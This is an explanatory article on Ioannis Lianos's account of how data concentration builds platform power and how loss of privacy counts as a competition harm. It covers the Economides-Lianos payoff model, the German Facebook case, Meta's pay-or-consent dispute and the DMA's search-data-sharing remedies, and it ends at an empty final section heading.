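# Ioannis Lianos on data concentration, personal data and competition harms

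## How data becomes market power in Lianos's account

Ioannis Lianos is a professor of competition law at University College London who writes about the economic power of large digital platforms. He was president of Greece's competition authority, the Hellenic Competition Commission, from August 2019 to January 2024 and has sat on the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal since 2024, according to *Ioannis Lianos*, his European University Institute profile. He was also part of the Greek delegation that negotiated the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on large platforms. He argues that control of data can create and protect market power, and that a platform does harm simply by using its power to take personal data on take-it-or-leave-it terms. The second claim relies on the first, since a platform without power could hardly impose such terms.

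Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what firms may do to their customers and rivals. Its central concept is market power, a firm's ability to set worse prices, quality or terms than competition would allow. A ferry company whose only rival on an island route is slow has some market power, because it can charge a little extra and keep most of its passengers. If the rival fails and nearly everyone uses the remaining company, that company has a dominant position, meaning market power strong enough that competition law places special duties on it. A firm may legally hold a dominant position but not abuse it. European lawyers distinguish two kinds of abuse. An exploitative abuse harms customers or suppliers directly, as when the ferry company makes every islander buy a meal with the ticket. An exclusionary abuse harms competition by shutting out rivals, as when the company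 pays the harbour to refuse other boats a berth.

### The data feedback loop

Lianos worked out his account of data with Nicholas Economides, an economist at New York University. In *Antitrust and Restrictions on Privacy in the Digital Economy*, Economides and Lianos (2020) start with what a platform records automatically when someone types a query into Google or posts on Facebook. The platform then adds files from data brokers, public records such as the census, and reports from trackers, the small pieces of code that follow people across other companies' websites. They cite a 2017 count by Ghostery, in which more than 77% of page loads contained at least one tracker. Google's trackers appeared on more than 60% of page loads and Facebook's on more than 27%.

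The data then improves both the platform's service to users and the advertising it sells. Past searches help a search engine answer later ones, especially unusual queries. User profiles let the platform sell targeted advertising, for which advertisers pay more. A rival without the data gives users worse answers and has less to offer advertisers. The leader earns enough to subsidise influential users to join. Users who want to leave face switching costs, so the platform can ask for still more data, through terms that Economides and Lianos call a requirement contract. In this data feedback loop, more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users.

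Economides and Lianos do not prove that the loop is strong. They concede that users get some benefit from it, but say the size of that benefit is unclear and suspect that platforms collect more data than they need to improve the service. They note that additional users make Google's search more precise, but leave the loop out of their formal model. They model what a platform does with power it already has, so the claim that data builds that power has to rest on history and on other models.

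Lianos's account takes its history of Facebook from *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019), written by a former advertising executive. It describes a market that in 2007 had hundreds of social networks, including ones from Google, Yahoo and MySpace. Facebook competed on privacy. It was a closed network, it let users opt out of having their information shared with advertisers, and it promised not to track them. In 2007 it tried to track them anyway through an advertising product called Beacon, which it withdrew after an outcry. It tried again in 2010 and again retreated. Facebook made tracking a condition of use only after it had gone public, it had reached a billion users and its competitors had left the market. By 2018 its Like button, one of the tools it can use to track people across the web, appeared on nearly 3 million websites. Facebook and Google together took 90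 to 99% of the yearly growth in US digital advertising.

Srinivasan regards the tracking as Facebook's equivalent of a monopoly price, with users giving up privacy instead of money. Economides and Lianos suggest that control of so much data may also have raised a barrier to new entrants. The order of events supports her reading better than their addition. Facebook began the pervasive tracking after it had won the market, so the tracking data cannot explain why it won, though the data may have helped it keep its position. A simpler reason that a social network gains users is that people join the one their friends are on.

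Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019) finds no breach of antitrust law in Facebook's rise. Its writer, an early Facebook user, did not take the company's statements as promises. This is an objection to calling the conduct illegal, but it does not refute the observation that Facebook's privacy terms got worse as its rivals disappeared.

Lianos and Motchenkova (2013), in *Market Dominance and Search Quality in the Search Engine Market*, model a single dominant search engine as a two-sided platform, a business that serves two groups at once, here users and advertisers. The engine chooses its prices and how much to invest in innovations that improve its results. In the model, the monopolist charges advertisers more and invests less in quality than would be best for everyone taken together (the social optimum). As a result, users get poorer results and the industry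 innovates more slowly. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, report that Lianos and Motchenkova favour making search engines share their databases and records of previous searches.

The social optimum is a demanding benchmark, since two or three competing search engines might also fall short of it. Lianos and Motchenkova assume the monopoly from the start, so their result concerns its effects and doesn't show whether data produced it.

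### From markets to ecosystems

Lianos has since come to think that a single market is too narrow a unit of analysis. An authority usually begins a case by defining a market as the products that customers treat as substitutes, and then asks whether the firm can raise prices or cut output in that market. In *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems*, Lianos (2024) objects that this kind of economics relies on an abstract picture of markets and defines market power too narrowly. The problem is clear when a service charges users nothing. In *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice*, Lianos and the strategy scholar Michael Jacobides propose analysing competition at the level of the digital ecosystem, a group of independent firms whose products complement one another under rules that one central firm usually sets. The central firm locks in customers and exploits bottlenecks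 that everyone else has to pass through.

In a set of slides, Lianos (2026) distinguishes three kinds of competition around games consoles. PlayStation's ecosystem competes with Xbox's. Within each ecosystem, makers of similar products compete with each other. Each maker also competes with the console company over who keeps the money they earn together, and might one day become its rival. An authority that looks only at substitutes will miss this third kind of competition, because a console and a game are not substitutes.

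Lianos calls the power at stake architectural power, a concept he developed with Bruno Carballa-Smichowski. He returned to it in January 2026 in *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, written with the legal scholars Klaas Hendrik Eller and Tobias Kleinschmitt. The paper connects architectural power with business models that give a firm enough control to change the structure of an entire industry. For example, the owner of an app store can decide which customer data the app makers see and which it keeps for itself, and whole businesses then organize themselves around that decision.

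In their 2026 paper, Lianos and colleagues favor combining public and private rules. They reject the view that a central firm's private rules are naturally better than regulation, but they also think that critics who see only power overlook how much an ecosystem needs private rules to work.

Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski (2022), in *A Coat of Many Colours*, propose metrics for two forms of this power. One is "panopticon power", named after the prison design in which a single guard can watch every cell. The other comes from unequal dependence between firms that create value together. They tested only the dependence measure, and report that it could help authorities avoid both wrongly finding a firm dominant and failing to recognise one that is. Such metrics give an authority a better idea of where to look for power, but it still cannot tell how much of that power comes from data.

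### The case that more data adds little

Google argues that its data gives it little market power. The company handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and in 2024 a US court ruled that it is a monopolist that had engaged in anticompetitive behaviour. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Google's position, which is that it succeeded through quality, that competition is "only a click away", and that the returns to additional data are modest. The argument is reasonable. If the thousandth search for a phrase adds almost nothing to what the engine learned from the first hundred, a rival with a tenth of the users can give nearly the same answers. Any remaining gap then comes from better engineering, which few people want competition law to punish.

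Theory cuts against Google here, up to a point. Prüfer and Schottmüller model two firms that take turns to invest in quality, while users move towards the better product. A firm that raises its quality by an amount *x* pays

γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is the share of users it had in the previous period, γ measures how hard innovation is in general, and α measures how much user data matters. A firm that had every user pays nothing for the second term. A firm that had none pays the full α on every unit of improvement. The feedback loop is in that term.

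Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, from almost any starting point, one firm ends up with the market if the contest lasts long enough. They measure the starting gap in quality on a scale from −1 to 1, where either end means one firm has all the users. The range of starting gaps from which both firms keep some users throughout *T* periods is narrower than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(*T*/2). With their illustrative values (α = 0.4, γ = 1 and *T* = 30), this limit is about 0.13, out of a possible 2.

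The losing firm then stops investing in innovation because it knows the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader stops because it no longer faces a threat. The leader's data now serves mainly to keep others out. None of this requires abuse. If the two firms share their user data, however, the second term disappears for both, which removes the force that tips the market. It is less certain that society gains, because two firms now pay for research where one did before, but Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations suggest that it does when α is high.

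Their model also explains how data can extend a firm's power from one market to the next, which Lianos's writing on ecosystems does not do explicitly. They call two markets connected if user data from one makes innovation cheaper in the other. In what they call a domino effect, a firm that dominates the first market can enter the second, tip it, and move on to a third.

This only partly answers Google. Any α above zero tips the market eventually, but that can take a long time. With α at 0.01, the formula allows a range as wide as 1.86 after 30 periods, which rules out almost nothing. The proof also assumes that quality has no upper limit, and Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit the weaker firm could catch up. So the theory shows that the loop can produce a monopoly, but the size of the returns to data has to be measured.

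### Measuring the returns in web search

In spring 2024, Allcott and colleagues, among them the economist Matthew Gentzkow, recruited 2,354 American desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 of them stayed to the end. Some users had to choose a search engine, and only 1.2% of the Google users among them chose Microsoft's Bing. The researchers offered others money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and a third of those who switched kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. Two thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

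Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Nearly half of those who complied were still using it two months later, some because they liked it and others because they forgot to switch back or did not bother to.

The researchers used Bing's logs to measure the value of data. For a year, they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and tracked how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. To separate the effect of data from changes in who was searching, they counted only improvements that came from Bing changing its top result. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same small amount to the click-through rate. They estimate that with all of Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

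Users also seemed not to care much about relevance. When the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, an effect that the researchers could not distinguish from zero, though it could be as large as nine. They then simulated the US desktop market under various policies, with the feedback from data included:

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain to users, per person per year |
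|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its search and click data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Choice screen when Chrome is installed | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Bing as permanent default | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Users fully informed and attentive, with no switching costs | 75.7% | $5.92 |
| The same, with data sharing | 75.6% | $5.94 |

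This weakens the case that a data feedback loop explains Google's lead over Bing. It only partly favors Google. The company would keep about three quarters of the market if everyone knew both search engines and chose carefully, so quality explains most of its share. But about 13 percentage points come from inattention and from users who have never tried Bing, and Google pays $26 billion a year for default positions that sustain both.

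Allcott and colleagues call their work on data more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions and covers only new search terms. Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation. A larger limit for Lianos's purposes is that the study does not model advertising, which is half of his mechanism. Fuller user profiles might let a search engine earn far more from each user even if the extra data hardly improved its results. Clicks on search results also cannot establish how the loop works on social networks or in AI models.

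Bing is also an unusual test case because it is already the second-largest search engine and has much more data than an entrant. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with an entrant, a small Munich company called Cliqz. In April 2020 Cliqz held its algorithm fixed and produced results using between 0.1% and 100% of its user data, and human assessors rated a sample without knowing where the results came from. Quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data for popular queries, but was still rising at 100% for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic. Cliqz roughly matched Google on popular queries and fell well behind on the rest.

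The two findings are compatible. Allcott and colleagues estimate from Bing's logs that going from one past search for a term to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 6.1 points, while giving Bing all of Google's data would raise it by 1.3 points. Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand searches, which an entrant has yet to collect. That favours a narrower version of Lianos's claim, in which data keeps newcomers out of search but explains little of the gap between Google and Bing. Even for newcomers, Klein and colleagues think access to data is necessary but probably not enough. Their experiment could not establish whether more data would have let Cliqz match Google, and Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

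## Loss of privacy as a competition harm

A platform with power can use that power against its own users, however it gained it. Economides and Lianos (2021), in *Privacy and Antitrust in Digital Platforms*, argue that Google and Facebook have done this by merging two markets, one where people get a service such as search or social networking and another where they could sell their personal data or decline to. A requirement contract ties the two together, so anyone who wants the service must hand over their data. Everyone then gets the same price for their data, zero, however much it is worth to the platform.

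Economides and Lianos call this a market failure. Competition authorities usually ask whether consumers end up worse off, and Economides and Lianos point out that weaker data protection can hurt consumers just as higher prices can. They could have argued from a right to privacy instead, as the EU did in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, but the argument from consumer harm also works in countries whose law recognises no such fundamental right. They add that a right to refuse consent helps users little when a dominant network requires consent to join.

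### A model of one user's data

Their model describes each user by three amounts of money. The user would pay up to *x* to use Google's search engine, the user's data is worth *y* to Google, and losing privacy costs the user *z*. At first, they assume that everyone knows these amounts. They then compare three regimes.

Under the requirement contract, Google collects data automatically. Economides and Lianos call this default collection "opt-in", contrary to common usage. A user accepts if the value of search, *x*, exceeds the loss of privacy, *z*. The user then gains *x* − *z* and Google gains *y*. If *z* is larger than *x*, the user stays away and neither side gains anything.

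With a consent-first default and competing buyers, people can search without giving up any data. Rival search engines push the price of search down to zero, and rival buyers bid the price of data up to its full value, *y*, so Google breaks even. Every user gets *x* from searching. Those for whom *y* exceeds *z* also sell their data and gain a further *y* − *z*.

Under monopsony, the default is the same, but Google is the only buyer of the data. It charges users a share *k* of what search is worth to them. It also knows each user well enough to offer only *z*, the lowest price that user would accept for the data. The user keeps (1 − *k*)*x* with or without a sale. Google gets *kx*, plus *y* − *z* on every sale.

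Economides and Lianos give the example values of *x*, *y* and *z* below, but not the names. The payoffs are calculated from their formulas, with *k* set to 0.5 for illustration.

| User (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Requirement contract | Consent first, competing buyers | Consent first, monopsony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 3, 1) | Ana 1, Google 3 | Ana 4, Google 0 | Ana 1, Google 3 |
| Ben (1, 3, 2) | Ben 0, Google 0 | Ben 2, Google 0 | Ben 0.5, Google 1.5 |
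| Cleo (3, 1, 2) | Cleo 1, Google 1 | Cleo 3, Google 0 | Cleo 1.5, Google 1.5 |

Ana's payoff and Google's add up to 4 in every regime, so competition only moves 3 from Google to her. Ben doesn't search under the requirement contract, so the total of 2 in the other regimes is new value. Half of it comes from his searches, and half from transferring his data, which he values at 2, to a company that values it at 3. Cleo gives up her data under the requirement contract even though it is worth more to her than to Google. She keeps it when she can search without giving it up, which adds 1 to the total. Competition also moves 1 from Google to her.

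In this model, the requirement contract wastes value only when people avoid the service, like Ben, or give up data that is worth more to them than to the platform, like Cleo. For everyone else, it only determines who gets the money. An authority that protects consumers will count Ana's loss as a harm, unlike an economist who gives a dollar the same weight whether Google or Ana has it.

The regime with competing buyers also changes both the default and the amount of competition. Under monopsony only the default changes, and Ana's payoff stays the same. The formulas imply that monopsony even leaves a user worse off than the requirement contract whenever *kx* exceeds *z*. If *k* is 0.75, Ana ends up with 0.5 instead of 1, and Google with 3.5, because Google now charges her 1.5 for search that used to be free and pays her only 1 for her data. Economides and Lianos write only that a user facing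 a monopsonist would not be "appreciably better off". The possibility of a loss strengthens their conclusion that a new default has to come with real or imitated competition for data.

### Poor information and other exploitation

Real users don't know these amounts. They cannot see what advertisers pay for their data. They may not realise that a platform collects it or passes it on, and they may underestimate how much losing it will harm them years later, when they can no longer get it back. Suppose someone values search at 2 and would lose 3 by giving up privacy, but thinks the loss is only 1. In the model, this person accepts the requirement contract and ends up at −1. Competition reduces the harm but doesn't correct the mistake. If rival buyers offer 1.5, the person will accept, even though the privacy they give up is worth 3 to them.

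In *Restrictions on Privacy and Exploitation in the Digital Economy*, a 2019 working paper published in the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* in 2021, Economides and Lianos describe other ways a dominant firm can exploit its users: excessive data extraction, personalised pricing, unfair terms and practices, and behavioural manipulation. Such claims fit naturally into EU law. Article 102 of the EU's treaty bans "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions", and the legal scholar Anne Witt explains that it does not also require the dominant firm to have shut out rivals. The argument is much harder to make under American antitrust law, which generally lets a lawful monopolist charge what it likes.

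A claim of excessive data extraction treats data as a price and alleges that it is too high. For prices in money, EU courts use a test from the 1978 case *United Brands*. They compare the price with the cost, then ask whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. *Excessive Data Collection as an Exploitative Abuse Under EU Competition Law* relates both steps to data, which has no obvious unit and no list price.

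Meta, Facebook's parent company, relied on *United Brands* to resist *Gormsen v Meta*, a collective action on behalf of British Facebook users. As the law firm Hausfeld recounts in *The substantive scope of the UK collective action regime*, the Court of Appeal saw "a surface logic" in the users' argument that if free access was a fair return in 2014 for data from Facebook itself, taking more valuable data later for nothing extra might be unfair. The appeal concerned whether the case could go ahead, so the judges did not have to decide how much data would be fair. Economides and Lianos similarly suggest comparing the terms with those offered before the abuse, or with those in a more competitive market.

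In personalised pricing, a seller uses what it knows about each customer to charge close to the most that customer would pay. This hurts some people and helps others, such as a student who can buy something only because of a discount. Botta and Wiedemann (2019), in *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, therefore want authorities to judge it case by case. Authorities can challenge unfair terms or manipulation without putting a price on data. For example, they can object to a clause that hides what a firm does with data, or to a screen that steers people away from refusing.

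Privacy can also matter when firms merge, as part of a product's quality. Economides and Lianos ask whether the combined data would let the merged firm exploit its users. But when Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the European Commission placed privacy concerns about the concentration of data outside competition law, according to the legal scholar Orla Lynskey. The US Federal Trade Commission approved the deal on condition that WhatsApp kept its promises to users. In practice, Lynskey writes, WhatsApp users got a take-it-or-leave-it choice and a notice that Facebook would receive their names and phone numbers.

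The Centre for Competition Policy (CCP) at the University of East Anglia proposed a stricter test to Britain's competition authority. Privacy should count only if a merger leaves people with less of it than they would otherwise have had, for example because it removes a more private alternative. The limit is sensible because it keeps merger review from becoming a general audit of how firms handle data. The Commission would still have had reason to examine privacy in the WhatsApp merger under this test.

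### Objections to the argument

Platforms reply that they already compensate users for their data with free services. This is partly true in the model, where Ana gains 1 under the requirement contract and prefers it to going without search. Economides and Lianos answer that this compensation costs the platform almost nothing and does not reflect what a person's data is worth.

Their alternative, cash for data, may be the wrong comparison, though. When Facebook still had many rivals, it attracted users by offering privacy, not money. More competition might well bring better terms again rather than payments. Monopoly would still harm users in that case, but the harm would be much harder to quantify.

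Firms that aren't dominant also use such contracts. The trackers Economides and Lianos describe are on most web pages, including those of publishers with many rivals, yet they call the requirement contract a direct result of market dominance. Their model compares a world with the contract to worlds without it, and does not show that competition would eliminate it. A court that wants proof that dominance caused the terms needs other evidence, such as the times Facebook backed away from tracking while it still had competitors.

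The model also leaves out the fixed cost of building a search engine. Economides and Lianos assume that serving one more user costs Google nothing, which is roughly right, but a search engine must first pay engineers and index the web. When search engines compete to buy data, they only break even before paying these fixed costs, so they could not stay in business. Users would have to pay for search, accept less than *y* for their data, or have fewer search engines to choose from. Their gains would then be smaller than those in the table. This does not show that Google needs today's terms to cover its costs, and its payments for default positions suggest that it could offer users somewhat better ones.

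Counting the benefit of one person's data to other users could reverse Cleo's result. If her data would improve other people's searches by a total of 1.5, keeping it private leaves everyone together 0.5 worse off instead of 1 better off. The measurements from Bing suggest that this benefit is small for a large search engine, though it may be much larger for a new one.

One person's data also reveals facts about others. Economides and Lianos cite research that predicted personality traits from a few Facebook likes. Such predictions work because data from many other people shows which traits tend to go with those likes. If one of two sisters with similar habits and health sells her data, the platform can guess much of what the other's would reveal. It then offers the second sister very little, and she accepts because she has little privacy left to protect. Both lose privacy for a low price,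 even if each would have preferred that neither sold. More buyers would not help the second sister, since they would all be bidding for what they could already guess. Because competition doesn't solve this problem, this objection damages the proposal for a data market more than the others do.

Some scholars reject a market for privacy or want to limit it. Costa-Cabral and Lynskey (2017), in *Family Ties*, tie personal data to dignity and autonomy as well as to money. Bamberger and Corren (2026) consider it an error to treat privacy only as a matter of consent, control and consumer choice. Economides and Lianos expect that ending the requirement contract will typically increase data collection, because people like Ben will start to sell. In the model, that happens only if the Bens outnumber the Cleos. Economides and Lianos would count the extra sales as a sign of a working market, but someone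 who thinks dignity is at stake might see them as a failure.

Costa-Cabral and Lynskey still want competition law to protect privacy. They suggest that when firms compete on how they treat data, authorities should use data protection law as a benchmark. A breach of that law, or a marked worsening of terms, can then indicate exploitation, and the authority doesn't have to put a price on data. The weakness of this approach is that a dominant firm, like any small firm, can break data protection law for reasons unrelated to dominance.

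### The German Facebook case

In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining user data from different sources, including its other services and outside websites, without users' consent. *How competition impacts data privacy*, a paper from interface, describes the case as the first to explicitly address anticompetitive harm to privacy. The authority found Facebook dominant in a market for private social networks that excluded YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter, WhatsApp and Instagram. Monti's slides, *Excessive data extraction as an abuse of dominance*, put Facebook's share of daily active users in that market at 95%.

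A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order within months. It doubted that the terms harmed competition or that Facebook's dominance had caused them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed in 2020 and let the order take effect. The federal court's main objection was that users could not choose a version of Facebook that used only data from their activity on Facebook itself. This objection is similar to the complaint about requirement contracts, though the judges reached it without putting a price on data.

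The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case in July 2023 that a competition authority may consider a breach of the GDPR when it examines an abuse of dominance, as long as it cooperates with the data protection authorities. This is close to what Costa-Cabral and Lynskey had proposed. The court also said that dominance does not automatically invalidate users' consent, but is relevant to whether they give it freely. Users who refuse must be able to keep using an equivalent version of the service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

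### "Pay or consent"

From November 2023, Meta required Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without ads, which cost at least 10 euros a month according to Fortune (2024). Economides and Lianos had discussed a paid version in 2020 and warned that a dominant platform might overcharge for it. In their model, a user who values privacy at less than the fee will not pay it, so a high enough fee restores the requirement contract for nearly everyone.

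The Digital Markets Act goes further than the court did. Article 5(2) requires gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the Commission designates, to get users' consent before combining their personal data between services. Gatekeepers must offer users who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's two-way choice broke this rule and fined the company €200 million, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports.

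By then Meta had added a free version with less personalised ads, which the decision did not cover. The Commission wrote to Meta in July 2025 that its offer needed more changes, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). That December, the Commission acknowledged Meta's promise to offer a new choice from January 2026 and said it would gather evidence on how many people took it up (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). A spokesperson told The Current that the case was not closed.

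Meta (2026) maintains that the less personalised option goes far beyond what the Act requires, and has appealed against the decision. On its new screens, users who choose ads over the subscription must then choose between personalised and less personalised ads. The European consumer organisation BEUC accepts that this is some improvement, but in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) it objects that the less personalised version still comes later in the process, that the personalised one is probably preselected, and that people who decline it get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026) calls for all three options on the first screen and no ad breaks.

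The ad breaks matter because if the free alternative were equally good in every other way, anyone in the model who cared at all about privacy would choose it, and Meta would have to pay for data or do without. The breaks annoy users and so discourage that choice, as a fee would. Meta could repeat the fixed-cost objection, saying that less personalised ads earn less, so it needs to show them more forcefully to cover the same costs. BEUC replies that having less data does not require ad breaks. It also cites draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board and European Commission (2025), under which the alternative should match the original in performance, experience and conditions of access.

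The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reported that Meta won a partial victory in an EU court that June, but the judgment concerned its status as a gatekeeper and did not resolve the dispute over consent. Another case directly concerns the zero price. In September 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether a company misleads consumers when it advertises a service as "free" while making money from their data. In March 2026, BEUC expected an answer within months.

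## Sharing, portability and separation of data as remedies

Asking for consent does little for users while one platform is the only buyer of their data, so Economides and Lianos look for remedies that create competition for the data, or at least imitate it. In ProMarket, an online magazine on competition policy, they admit that remedies that fully reverse the harm are hard to find, because the harm has many parts and has long entrenched the platforms, so they list partial ones. Some would strengthen users' bargaining position or make it easier for them to leave the platform, while others would give data to rivals or restrict the platform's own use of it.

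### Bargaining power for users

Google loses almost nothing if one user rejects its terms, but it would lose a great deal if ten million rejected them together. Economides and Lianos suggest that competition authorities help users bargain collectively over what platforms pay for data. Users could also form collecting societies, like those that license songs for musicians, and people who care a lot about privacy could join one that sells less data. A regulator could also cap how much data platforms collect, which should raise the price of the data they can still collect.

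A collecting society might also help where more buyers cannot, as with the two sisters whose data reveals so much about each other. A society that represents both could hold out for a price that reflects their combined loss. But most people like them would need to join, since the platform can learn nearly as much from those who stay out. Economides and Lianos likewise expect privacy-minded users to gain from bargaining only if there are enough of them.

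Economides and Lianos also propose an agency that would collect each user's data and license it to any platform that pays. If Ana's data is worth 3 to Google and 2 to a rival, she would receive 5. The licences would have to be non-exclusive, because an exclusive one would create another monopsony. They concede that a fair price is hard to determine. It should match the price in a competitive market, but no such market exists because people prefer large networks, and a dominant network will pay less than a competitive price.

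Buyers have reason to outbid each other when only one of them can have the data. But if Google and its rival can both license Ana's data, Google has no reason to offer 3 unless the agency can credibly refuse to license it for less. The price then depends on how well the agency bargains. The agency also becomes a very large store of personal data.

### Making it easier to leave

Data portability lets users take their data from one service to another. Economides and Lianos would let people export their search history or their social graph, the record of whom they are connected to. Someone could bring ten years of searches to a new search engine and get personalised results on the first day. An exported social graph would be less useful on a new network if the user's friends hadn't joined it.

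Interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together, deals with that problem. Facebook would have to let its users exchange messages with people on other networks, so that anyone who disliked its privacy terms could leave without losing touch. Google would let people send one query to several search engines at once. Users who stayed might also benefit if Facebook improved its terms to keep them.

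Economides and Lianos do not discuss how these two remedies affect other people's privacy. A list of friends is also data about the friends, and a message from a more private network to a Facebook user still ends up on Facebook.

### Data for rivals and limits on the incumbent

A data commons would open up data that public bodies have gathered. It would help new firms without taking anything from a platform, but governments don't have records of what people click on. In a data club, companies would pool their own data under high privacy standards and let others join. This would suit small firms that each have too little data. Economides and Lianos warn that clubs need supervision because they could become cover for a cartel, for instance if the members agreed not to compete on privacy.

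Data separation would instead bar a platform from using personal data gathered from members of its wider ecosystem unless they explicitly agreed. Economides and Lianos think this may be easier than a break-up and would reduce the largest platforms' data advantage. The weak point is again consent, since a publisher that depends on Google for advertising may have to agree. They also want a company that buys a rival with a more protective privacy policy to keep that policy, which would have mattered when Facebook bought WhatsApp.

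The most drastic remedies Economides and Lianos consider are structural. An authority could split Google into identical competitors, make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp, or bar a platform from related markets such as online travel. Economides and Lianos doubt that a split would last, since users would gather on one network again. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model supports this doubt. In it, even firms that start almost equal usually end with a single winner. Barring a platform from related markets may bring only temporary relief, or turn into detailed regulation.

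American courts have been unwilling to break up large technology companies. US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the Google advertising technology case, the judge ordered changes in conduct instead, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports.

### Can rivals share searches safely?

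Portability, licensing and data clubs give more firms access to personal data, which is in tension with remedies that limit access, such as separation and consent. Lianos and Economides try to reconcile them by attaching conditions: users should agree before their data moves, data pools should meet high privacy standards, and platforms should keep data from different sources apart.

Search data is a difficult case for this answer. Klein and colleagues found that a small search engine most needs data on rare queries, but these are also the queries most likely to identify someone. Suppose a woman searches for her own name, then for an HIV clinic, then for "knee pain after running". A rival search engine could learn from all three, but anyone who saw the first two together would know something very private about her.

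Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines, after anonymising the personal data of the people who searched. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains the method the Commission imposed on 16 July 2026. Google first removes account names, IP addresses and exact times, so that a recipient cannot readily link one person's searches. It then deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. Finally, it makes details such as location less precise, and deletes more queries where necessary, until every user is in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group will have at least 29,000 members.

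Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data and may not try to identify anyone. They may use it to improve their search services, but not for advertising, consumer profiling or training general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor checks them before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

This scheme uses two of Lianos's conditions, privacy standards and separation, but not consent. Google passes on the woman's searches without asking her, and nobody pays her for them. Requiring consent would respect her choice but might leave rivals with too few searches to be useful. The scheme addresses the exclusion of rivals, which may help her indirectly through better search engines, but it does not address the exploitation that Economides and Lianos describe.

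It also leaves some risk. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, commented on a draft in May without endorsing it as a whole. She wanted the Commission to make clear that contracts can only reduce the risk that remains after Google has altered the data. Her board also noted that including AI chatbots among the recipients could affect the means of identifying people. Anonymisation protects only the person searching, so data protection law still applies to information about people named in the queries. Economides and Lianos note that researchers have long been able to infer identities from anonymised data. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if the facts change.

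Stronger privacy protection also makes the data less useful. Google's first proposal removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries, and the Commission reports no meaningful uptake. The new method should keep many unusual combinations of ordinary words, but it still deletes rare terms, and a small search engine may have few other chances to learn from them.

### The case against forced sharing

Even perfectly anonymous sharing could reduce investment. Google would pay to attract searches and then have to let its rivals learn from them, while the rivals would have less reason to attract their own. *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?*, a paper from the think tank Bruegel, adds that one-way sharing may increase competition and still leave users worse off. If users move to small search engines that share nothing back, no engine learns from all the searches. How much this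 matters depends on how quickly results improve with data. The paper therefore recommends that all search engines share with each other, whatever their size, and that users be able to take their search history to a rival in real time.

The Commission replies that Google keeps its incentive to innovate because it shares data, not its algorithms. Recipients may not systematically copy its results. They receive the data at least seven days late and for at most five years. They pay what the sharing costs Google plus a reasonable return, and Google can ask for more in exceptional cases, for example if it shows that its own use of the data no longer covers the cost of collecting it. These terms protect most of what Google earns from a better algorithm. They do remove the benefit of exclusive data, which a remedy for concentrated data can hardly avoid.

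This objection is also hard to reconcile with Google's claim that more data adds little. If Google is right, sharing should barely affect its incentive to invest, although it would also barely help an established rival. In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, sharing data with Bing left Google's market share unchanged, which also suggests that sharing would have little effect.

New search engines have more to gain, but the Commission does not admit all of them. Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. A start-up that has raised less cannot get the data until it has offered search in the EU for two years.

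The security objections apply however valuable the data is. In *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, Schwartz (2026) reports Google's claim that the EU decisions will make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" and weaken security on Android, its phone operating system. "Search history" is misleading here, since recipients get separate queries, not a record of each person's searches. But every recipient is another place data could leak from, and audits can only make that less likely. In the US, Google must also license search ads to competitors, and it argues that it would have more trouble detecting fraud on their sites (MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*).

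### The American and European orders

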